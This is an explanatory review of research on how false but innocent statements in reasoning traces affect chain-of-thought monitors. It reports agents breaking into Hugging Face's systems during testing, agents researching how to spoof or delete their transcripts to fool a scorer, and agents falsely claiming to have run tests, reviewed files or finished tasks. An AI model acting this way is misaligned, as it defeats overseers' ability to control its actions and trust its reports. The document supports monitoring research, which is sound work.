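# Do confabulations in reasoning traces make chain-of-thought monitors less accurate?

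## What is a confabulation in a reasoning trace, and how could it mislead a monitor?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers often use a second model or classifier, called a monitor, to check the trace for signs that the first model is breaking rules, deceiving someone or about to cause harm.

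Traces also contain false statements, such as a wrong fact, a wrong sum, or a report of a step the model never took. A false statement is a confabulation if the model presents it as true and shows no sign of intending to deceive. Confabulations occur in both harmless and harmful traces, and it is not obvious whether they make a monitor that looks for deceit more or less likely to flag a trace.

### What a monitor reads and what it returns

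Much of the case for reading traces appears in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), which argues that a trace can contain things a final answer would not. Training mostly rewards a reasoning model for its answer rather than the text before it, so there is little pressure to keep an intention to misbehave out of that text. The paper gives two reasons to expect useful material there. On hard tasks, the model needs the trace as working memory, because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can perform only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back. On easier tasks, models tend to think out loud anyway.

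Neither reason requires the sentences to be true. A wrong intermediate figure can sit in working memory just as well as a right one.

According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), a monitor may review an agent's actions, its trace, or both. An agent here is a model that works through tools such as a command line or a browser, and its actions are its tool calls and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the trace outperform monitors that see only actions, but that result concerns the detection of misbehaviour in general and does not isolate false statements. A monitor that sees only actions never encounters a confabulation in the trace, while one that sees only the trace cannot check it against the actions. A monitor with both could compare them, though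 it may not do so.

The usual monitor is a language model prompted to rate how suspicious the material looks. It returns a score, say from 0 to 100, and the system flags scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. According to Korbak and colleagues, the system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action, or send it for closer review. Real systems can have several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (which read the model's internal state, not its text), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

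AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). No trace monitor was running. OpenAI later reported that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).

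Meanwhile, models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. If monitors have less text to go on, it matters more that the remaining text is reliable.

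### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 traces, of which 50 are harmful. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful traces | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless traces | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful traces that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The other 10 are misses. Specificity is the share of harmless traces that it passes, 912 of 950, or 96%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags, 38 of 950, or 4%, and these flags are false alarms. Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, 40 of 78, or about 51%. Nearly half the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate because harmless traces far outnumber harmful ones.

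Now suppose that 100 of the harmless traces contain a confabulation, and the monitor flags 30 of them instead of 4. False alarms rise from 38 to 64. The false positive rate rises only from 4% to 6.7%, but precision drops to 38%. Sensitivity stays the same, so a study that reports only sensitivity would not show the change.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag and on what the monitor is meant to detect. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with a high false positive rate can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts plain mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A monitor that flags a confabulation as a mistake is therefore correct, but it raises a false alarm if it makes an intent judgement, which is a judgement that the model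 meant to deceive or break rules.

### Where the word comes from

Confabulation is a clinical term. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described the phenomenon in amnesic patients, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated a dream-like, spontaneous form from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that fills a gap in memory. Kopelman's 1987 study gave the two forms their current names, spontaneous and provoked. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes provoked confabulations as responses to direct questions and spontaneous ones as arising without any external stimulus.

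*Stranger than Fiction* describes a man with frontal brain damage who says he has been married for four months, although he has been married for 30 years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He is sincere both times. The second answer is relevant to models because a false statement that defends an earlier false statement looks very much like a cover story.

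The clinical idea of confabulation combines falsehood, plausibility and lack of intent, and this combination also applies to language models. Other parts of the idea are harder to apply. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients who confabulate have a strong feeling of being right, but nobody can detect such a feeling from a trace. Kopelman's two types are also a poor fit. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* notes that they leave even some patients' confabulations unclassified. A model's text also nearly always follows a prompt, so "without any external stimulus" has no clear equivalent.

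*The Character of Confabulation* tried the transfer anyway, using style of delivery to classify confident, elaborate fabrications as spontaneous and briefer wrong answers as provoked. It sorted 200 responses to trivia questions from a small model (1.5 billion parameters). With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, 29% in the spontaneous style and 37% in the provoked. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time. The study involved no monitor, so it is evidence about how a model fails, but not about what a reader of its trace would conclude.

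Some researchers use "confabulated" for reasoning that has little effect on the model's answer, whether or not it is true. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) counts 103,218 "confabulated steps" across 70 pairings of model and benchmark, meaning steps that barely change the model's commitment to an answer. Korbak and colleagues similarly use the word for a trace that can be altered without changing the output.

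### Lies, unfaithful reasoning and motivated reasoning

A lie differs from a confabulation in what the speaker believes. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deception in agents, gives the example of an agent that says it has downloaded a file after its tool reported that the file does not exist. The paper defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation. Its test shows the agent the relevant facts beforehand, so ignorance is unlikely to explain a false statement. In ordinary work, an agent may not have seen the relevant facts.

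A reasoning trace is unfaithful when it misreports what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review an experiment in which researchers put the correct option in the same position in every multiple-choice example. Models often picked the option in that position, and their traces never mentioned the pattern. Such a trace is unfaithful even if every statement in it about the subject matter is true, because it omits the real cause of the answer.

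In motivated reasoning, a model argues for a conclusion it already favours. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" in the prompt. The model produced a derivation of several steps that used spurious arithmetic to reach 4.

Confabulation and motivated reasoning can overlap. The invented arithmetic in the trigonometry case is false, and if the model was not trying to fool anyone, it is a confabulation within motivated reasoning. A monitor may therefore react to the slant of the argument rather than the false step, so studies of motivated reasoning are only indirect evidence about confabulation.

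A harder problem is that the definition's phrase "no sign of intent to deceive" describes the available evidence, not the model's inner state. Any study that labels traces by reading them will therefore count a lie that leaves no sign as a confabulation. Xu and colleagues report that their automated judge agreed with the majority view of human annotators on 97% of 100 sampled cases. This is good evidence that the judge reads a trajectory much as people do, but people can misread intent too.

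### What the false statement is about

It helps to sort confabulations by subject, since the subject decides how anyone could check the statement and how much it resembles deceit.

Some confabulations are about the world, including mathematics. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it is 13, then later uses 13 without mentioning the correction. A reader can find the error by calculating the length. Few readers would suspect bad intent from the wrong number, but the unacknowledged switch to the right one also makes the trace unfaithful.

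Other confabulations are false claims about the model's own actions, such as that it opened a file, searched a database, or asked for permission. Logs can often show whether these claims are true. They are also the most likely to be mistaken for deceit, because a person who said the same thing would usually be lying. People rarely forget within minutes whether they did something, and a monitor trained on human writing may well apply the same assumption to a model.

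A model can also be wrong about its own reasoning. According to the internal analysis that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, together with features that do the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described a different method. It gave this explanation afterwards, not in a reasoning trace, but similar statements ("I chose this option because...") often appear in traces. Ordinary logs can't show whether they are true. A monitor probably wouldn't notice a false one unless the true cause came to light, in which case it might read the statement as concealment.

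The remaining kind of confabulation is about the model's situation, such as who is watching, what the user has authorised, or whether the files are real. The standard example is "This is only a test", and a real case occurred in the Hugging Face incident. Henry recounts that investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts because they falsely believed that a scorer would read them. The agents were apparently sincere in this belief but acted on it deceptively, and METR found successful small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The reasoning around a confabulation can therefore still be deceptive, and a monitor that excused everything near an honest mistake would have excused this spoofing.

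Based on these definitions, false claims about actions and about the situation seem most likely to be mistaken for deceit, but this needs testing.

### A test run that never happened

A coding agent fixing a bug might write near the end of its trace, "I ran the tests and all 14 passed," when the log contains no test run.

This may be an honest error. The agent read the test file, counted 14 tests, worked out that its change should pass them and planned to run them. Much later in the session, with the plan still in its context, it wrote as though it had run them.

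It may be a lie, in which case the agent had the information that no run had occurred and wrote the sentence so that someone would accept the work.

The sentence may instead be a careless summary. The agent may have gone through the 14 tests by hand, or run a quick syntax check, and loosely described that as "ran the tests". The sentence is still false, but the agent did do some checking.

The sentence and the log are identical in all three cases, so only other evidence could distinguish them. That evidence could be an earlier line such as "no time for the tests, I'll say they passed", a run that the agent tried and abandoned, invented test output, or a correction in the final report. The log may also be incomplete, in which case the sentence could be true.

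Something close to this happens in coding agents' final messages, though the evidence doesn't cover their reasoning traces. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared these messages with the agents' command logs and counted three kinds of mismatch together. One was a claim that tests pass when the agent had run none. Google's Gemini CLI produced at least one of the three in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2, while most configurations produced none. The combined count doesn't separate out the false claims about tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), by contrast, the agents whose tool calls the author could read ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps.

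*Truthgate* (2026) distinguishes reports of "done" that hide a failure from reports of "done" that admit it. It gave a small coding agent tasks that were impossible to complete. In 36 runs the agent never hid a failure, but in 4 of the 12 runs under one version of the prompt, it submitted "done" and disclosed the problem in the same report. A checker that compared only the word "done" with the test results would have treated those four as false claims of success. The pilot used one small model on toy tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger agents, but the distinction still applies to them. The agent in the running example makes no such admission in its trace, so it could still have made an honest error, lied or summarized its work carelessly.

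### Three possible effects on a monitor

Confabulations could cause false alarms. A monitor that sees the claim about 14 passing tests and notices that no tests were run may conclude that the agent is deceiving its user. Testing this hypothesis would require pairs of harmless traces that match in task and actions and differ only in the false statement. The monitor would have to flag the version with the statement more often. A correlation in ordinary traffic would not be enough, because problem difficulty could explain it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that even correct answers often come with invalid traces, more often on harder problems, and harder problems may make a monitor more suspicious even without a false statement.

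Confabulations could also cause a monitor to miss harmful actions. For example, an agent might write "this is the staging copy, so it is safe to remove" and then delete a customer database. A monitor that believes the sentence may pass an action it would have flagged if the agent had given no explanation. A monitor could also overlook one telling line in a harmful trace that contains many small errors. To test for these effects, researchers could add an innocent false statement to harmful traces, leave the harmful action and any incriminating text in place, and check whether the monitor's sensitivity falls. In the database example, if the false reassurance misleads the monitor, a monitor that reads the trace should flag the deletion less often when the reassurance is present, while one that sees only the actions should flag both versions equally often.

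The last possibility is discounting, in which a monitor that has seen many false statements gives traces in general less weight. Training, examples in the monitor's prompt, or a developer's instruction not to trust what agents write could cause this. A test for discounting would measure how the monitor responds to a true and incriminating sentence, such as "I'll skip the check and hide it", in a trace with no false statements. If that sentence raises the monitor's score less after it has seen many confabulations than it did before, the monitor is discounting. Unlike hidden warnings, discounting can make a monitor misjudge a trace that contains no false statements.

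These effects can offset one another. A monitor that discounts the reasoning trace would raise fewer false alarms over confabulations but miss more misbehavior, so its overall accuracy could stay the same. If an agent's statements about its own actions are often wrong, a good monitor should rely on them less and on the action log more. But it should not extend that distrust to admissions of intent, which may be as informative as ever and which no log can replace.

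## How often do traces contain false but innocent statements?

How much confabulations can reduce a monitor's accuracy depends partly on how common they are. False statements can cause few false alarms if they appear in only one harmless trace in a thousand, but if they appear in one in three, the monitor has to process them routinely. No study appears to have measured the share of ordinary reasoning traces that contain a false statement with no sign of intent to deceive. Several studies have measured related rates in mathematics, factual recall and agents' reports of their own work. Those rates range from under 1% to over 75%, and much of the variation arises because the studies counted different things.

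### Invalid working behind correct answers

Researchers can count false statements most strictly in mathematics, because a program can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2) only on correct working for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested the models on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems at each level. A trace passed if it defined every quantity before using it, computed each one from the right inputs, made no arithmetic errors and ended with the requested quantity.

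Among correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 0.5% had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. The models were trained on no faulty working and had no incentive to conceal anything, so these errors are innocent.

However, 352 of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers at the hardest level did not parse, so they don't clearly assert anything false. Another 384 had sound form and arithmetic but misdescribed the problem, nearly always by computing a quantity from the wrong inputs. These come closest to confabulations, and they accompany about 16% of correct answers at that level. A reader who checks only the arithmetic can miss such an error when two quantities happen to be equal. In one problem, the number of manatees per marsh and the number of salivary glands per manatee are both 21, so a trace that uses the wrong one to count a manatee's organs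 still gets the right total.

The count leaves out the 42% of the hardest problems that the model got wrong, where false steps are probably more common. The paper also cautions against extrapolating from models this small to frontier systems. False steps may still become more common as problems get harder in those systems, and Korbak and colleagues expect a model to depend most on its trace when problems are hard.

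Another experiment in the same paper shows why measuring answer accuracy can't replace checking the trace. The researchers trained some models on problems paired with traces from other problems. These models still answered 82% of problems correctly within the difficulty range they were trained on, mostly because they did well on short problems, but they never wrote a valid trace.

### False facts on the way to an answer

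Factual questions need a different check because no program has a complete list of true facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini-2.5-Flash two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 100 traces for each question. A second model extracted the factual claims from each trace. The researchers discarded claims that only repeated the question or gave away the answer, then had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each remaining claim separately with web search. They called a trace clean if all its claims were correct and hallucinated if any were wrong.

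On SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of hard factual questions, 41.4% of traces without a false fact reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with one. On EntityQuestions, which builds simpler questions from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. A trace can therefore contain a false fact and still reach the right answer, but these figures don't measure how often traces contain false facts.

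Part of the gap arises because obscure questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces within the same question, using only questions with at least 10 traces that contained false facts and 10 that didn't. They plotted the accuracy of the traces with false facts against that of the clean ones and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. A slope below 1 means that traces with false facts were still less accurate, but the practical effect looks modest. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct, instead of any trace that mentioned facts, raised expected accuracy by 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

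Even the comparison within questions doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, note that the false facts in this study arose naturally instead of being inserted. The model's confidence, or some other property of the trace, could explain the difference.

The fact check may also have put some obscure true facts in the false group, because the verifier was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way. Yu and colleagues would label such claims unknown, because failing to find a source in an open search does not make a claim false. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 of the verifier's labels by hand, 10 of each kind, and found all of them accurate, but a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate as high as about one in four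 for each kind.

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models about internet standards, where the published documents settle what is true, and used automated tools and human checkers to label each claim in the traces. In traces that led to correct answers, 0.68% of claims were false. That is an average of 0.25 per trace, so at most one trace in four contained any. In traces that led to hallucinated answers, 12.78% of claims were false, or nearly seven per trace. The rate reached 18.14% when the question contained planted errors and the model accepted them. Lu and colleagues selected all of these groups by the outcome of the answer, so none of the figures estimates the rate in ordinary traffic.

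Their results do suggest that false statements cluster and that the text around them changes. Phrases such as "but wait" appeared about 28 times in a trace with a hallucinated answer and 13 times in one with a correct answer. The hallucinated traces were longer, but not by enough to explain the difference. Sometimes the model recognised a planted error but still invented further facts to support it. These inventions are also motivated reasoning, because they support a conclusion that the prompt had suggested.

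### What happens when someone inserts the false statement

Researchers can isolate the effect of a false statement by adding one to a trace and letting the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They took correct traces from nine open-weight models and cut them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut, a separate language model wrote a fabricated mathematical fact or a wrong reasoning step. The original model then continued the trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

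Most models recovered from the insertions nearly every time, in science and logic as well as mathematics. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Insertions near the start did more harm than later ones. In one example, the inserted text contained a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The model responded with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an insertion and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

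Recovering from a false fact made the traces longer. Seven of the nine models wrote between 11% and 21% more than in their original traces, and the smallest wrote 66% more. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the falsehood was not the reason. Accuracy fell most consistently when the researchers paraphrased the trace so far. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed most of the hedging, and the models then expressed less doubt for the rest of the trace.

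These results look more reassuring than those on factual recall, possibly because of the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so each model had what it needed to notice the contradiction. A model often makes up a fact because it lacks the real one, and then it has nothing to correct the error with. Lu and colleagues found correction much harder in that situation. Editing the hallucinated claims in a trace improved the final outcome in only 22.5% of cases.

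The experiment used inserted errors, so it doesn't measure how often models confabulate unprompted, and it didn't involve a monitor. But it raises the question of how to count false statements that a model later retracts. If a model makes a false statement, retracts it two sentences later and answers correctly, a count that ignores retractions will treat the trace like one in which the model built on the error. A monitor should probably treat the two differently.

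### "Confabulated" text that may be true

The figures for "confabulated" steps in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* come from comparing a model's text with its internal activations, not from checking whether its statements are false. The researchers tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step of a trace, they used the activations to estimate how strongly the model already favoured the correct answer, then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the text matched on 61.9% of steps on average.

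The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches by type and classed 58.0% as "confabulated continuation", which is text written after the model has apparently settled on its answer. Replacing text at these steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answer.

Nobody checked whether the sentences in these steps were true. Suppose a model has settled on 102 and then writes, "6 times 17 is 102, so that fits." The sentence is true, but it could still count as confabulated because the model wrote it after deciding. The 58.0% is also a share of mismatches, not of steps or traces, so it isn't a rate of false statements.

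The study measured a form of unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misleads readers about when the model reached its answer. This is only indirectly relevant to confabulation. A false statement that appears after the model has reached its answer probably won't change that answer, so a developer who looks only at answers won't notice it.

### False claims about an agent's own actions

In a large 2026 study, researchers checked agents' claims about their own work against logs and other records, but the claims came from the agents' final reports, not their reasoning traces.

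Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. They ran 12 models on five such tasks, for 1,140 runs in total, and used the tool logs to identify which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line of it. A language model then compared each final report with the list of opened files.

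Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 35.9% of all runs, or 52.8% of the incomplete ones, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed to have reviewed everything. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate, with false claims in 8% of its runs, but in another 54% it didn't mention the unopened files. Counts of false statements miss these omissions, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is open about what it skipped.

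The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and the authors warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. They also defined overclaiming without reference to intent. The agent had the record of opened files in its own context, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than it would be for an obscure fact. But an agent could still make a false claim innocently. If it hands part of the job to a second agent, it may repeat that agent's account without checking it. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Opus 5 model can do this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may also reward reports that look successful. A habit learned that way could produce false claims without any plan to deceive, but it would look much like motivated reasoning.

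*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the database. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times across 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 35.6% of those failures, the agent told the customer that the job was done. Advani identified these claims by searching closing messages for set phrases, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels.

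The rate was 45% for failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps, older models such as GPT-4o reported success in 75.8% of the failures that Advani analysed. He left out agent designs that always report success and runs that ended without a report.

He also observed that Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success in 79% of its failures, and that its reasoning traces tended to contain arguments that the task was complete instead of checks that it was. A monitor that read those traces would have seen both the false claim and a justification for it.

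Developers' own documents mostly give the direction of change rather than rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, or to hallucinate inputs, but the summary gives no rate. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Digital Applied's commercial guide to the earlier model's system card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Calling the summaries "dishonest" assumes intent, so the figure may include honest errors as well as lies. It also seems low next to the file-review results, in which Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its runs.

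### Why the rates do not compare

Fable 5's two figures differ because the tasks and definitions differ, and the same problem affects every comparison between these studies.

| Task | What counted as false | Base of the percentage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic maths, 23 operations | Any invalid step | Correct answers | 31.6% |
| Internet standards | A false claim | Claims in traces with correct answers | 0.68% |
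| File review by agents | A claim to have reviewed every file | All runs | 35.9% |
| Customer service by agents | A claim to have finished the job | Failed runs | 35.6% |
| Personal apps | A report of success | Failed runs with a report | 75.8% |

The figures for file review and customer service are almost identical, but the customer-service figure is a share of failures only. As a share of all conversations, it is about 6%. Whether a rate counts false claims or traces containing at least one false claim matters just as much. Traces about internet standards that had a correct answer contained about 37 claims each. If each claim had a 0.68% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false claim in a trace would be 1 − 0.9932³⁷, or about 22%.

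Human judgement adds further variation. Two annotators labelled 48 traces for Yu and colleagues, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 on unsupported premises and 0.73 on invalid inferences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Both worked from the same division of each trace into steps, which made agreement easier.

Rates also depend on how readily a model answers. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. It also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such a statement falls between a confabulation and a lie, because the model may not know that the answer is false but does misstate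 its confidence.

Results like these leave open whether better reasoning causes more false statements. Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specific change improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable. Many of the studies compared whole systems that differed in several ways at once, including training data and rewards. Because well-controlled studies are lacking, the survey does not rule out the effect.

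Error rates from mathematics and recall are an especially poor guide to how often agents misreport their own actions. A wrong step in a sum usually comes from faulty working, and a wrong date comes from a gap in knowledge. An agent that claims to have opened a file already has the relevant record in its context, so better arithmetic or recall would not obviously make its claim more accurate. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues found that the more capable models were about as likely as the others to mislead the user once they had left a review incomplete. Fabrication rates in chemistry models and error labels on physics traces are likewise specific to their subjects.

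It is also harder to establish that false statements are innocent in agents than in small models trained on arithmetic. Yu and colleagues point out that a false statement does not establish intent, even if the model repeats it or contradicts itself. They say researchers need to change the model's incentives and test what information it had to support a claim of deception. Smyth and colleagues could show what was in the agents' context, but neither they nor Advani varied the incentives. Some of the false claims counted in both studies may therefore be lies, and the rate of innocent ones could be anywhere below the reported totals.

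## Can monitors recognise a false statement when they read one?

Whether a confabulation causes a false alarm or a miss depends partly on whether the monitor notices it is false. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking monitors to look for errors, so the results show what errors a monitor can detect but not what it would conclude about the model's intent.

### Natural mistakes in physics solutions

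Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They chose 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve them in numbered steps. The false statements in the 237 traces are confabulations about physics and mathematics, because nobody inserted errors or gave the models a reason to deceive. The models wrote these solutions for a reader, so the solutions are probably tidier than the text a reasoning model writes for its own use.

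Of the 237 traces, 130 had a right answer and no false step, and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. The paper calls these 24 the critical traces, because anyone who checks only the answer will pass all of them.

The researchers labelled the first step in each trace that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. A false claim counts even if a later step corrects it or the answer doesn't depend on it. Abandoned approaches and plausible but unproven claims don't count. This label fits confabulation well because it depends on whether a statement is false, not on how much damage it did.

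Annotators agreed much more often on whether a trace contained an error than on where the error was. In a pilot, six annotators worked through 18 traces. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step. For the main set, physicists labelled 174 of the traces, while two language models separately debated the labels for all 237. On the traces they shared, the two sets of labels agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

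### Eight monitors without the reference answer

In the basic condition, each monitor read the question, the complete trace and the labelling rules. It then reported whether the trace contained an error and, if so, where the first one was.

| Monitor | Traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 35.0% | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
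| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30.0% | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The eight monitors averaged 0.637.

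DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity, but only because it flagged nearly every trace, including about 92% of the clean ones. Fable 5 caught fewer of the faulty traces but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the clean ones. The two strongest monitors did much better than the other six, so a developer who uses a strong monitor should expect better results than the mean of 0.637.

Even so, finding the false statement was much harder than detecting that a trace was faulty. On average, monitors flagged a faulty trace and named the right step in 26.1% of cases. They named the wrong step more often, choosing one that was too early in 14.7% of cases and too late in 20.9%. In the remaining 38.3%, they raised no flag or named no step. Disputed labels explain some of the low success rate. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, the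 monitors found it 38.2% of the time.

Monitors may flag errors late because a mistake can become visible only in a later step, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out in its study of how to locate the first error in arithmetic, mathematical and medical reasoning. For example, a wrong assumption in step 3 might look reasonable until it produces an impossible value in step 7. A monitor that flags step 7 has found a real problem, but anyone who then checks only that step may find that it follows correctly from the earlier steps.

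Monitors did slightly worse when they had to judge each step before seeing the later ones. Mean balanced accuracy fell to 0.614, and they located the first error in 19.6% of faulty traces. A monitor that decides at every step also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it would flag about 21% of clean 12-step traces. This matters for any monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts.

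### What the reference answer changed

The researchers then gave the monitors the reference answer as well. One version of the prompt presented it as an unverified proposal, and another presented it as correct but warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. Mean balanced accuracy rose to 0.712 with the answer presented as unverified and to 0.796 with the answer presented as correct.

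A monitor could get all of that gain without reading the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues scored a simple rule that flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the reference. The rule flags all 83 wrong-answer traces, none of the 24 critical ones and no clean traces. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, well above the monitors' mean, although it can't identify false steps.

The monitors seem to have relied heavily on the same comparison. When they were given the certified answer, their mean sensitivity rose by 29.9 percentage points on wrong-answer traces. On critical traces it fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0), so there is no evidence that the answer helped on those traces and no firm evidence that it hurt. Qwen3 32B was close to guessing without the answer, but with it flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces, almost as many as Fable 5,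 which flagged 98.8%.

In another version of the experiment, monitors gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer. Among the traces they had passed, they then reversed their verdicts on 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces but only 18.0% of the critical traces. Seeing a right answer also made them withdraw some correct flags on critical traces, more often than when the researchers only asked them to reconsider.

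### False reference answers

Wrong-answer traces and critical traces may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To control for such differences, Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of the monitors on the same traces and changed only the answer that the prompt described as correct.

For 82 of the wrong-answer traces, monitors received the trace's own wrong answer as the certified one. They flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these traces than when they had the true answer. They also flagged 38.9 points fewer than when they had no answer, so the lack of the true answer explains only part of the drop.

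The matching false answer led monitors to pass traces even when they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had correctly identified the step containing the error. Monitors passed only 2 of those traces when given the true answer, but 98 when given the matching false one. Strong monitors were just as vulnerable. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these traces with no answer, but only 19.2% with the matching false answer.

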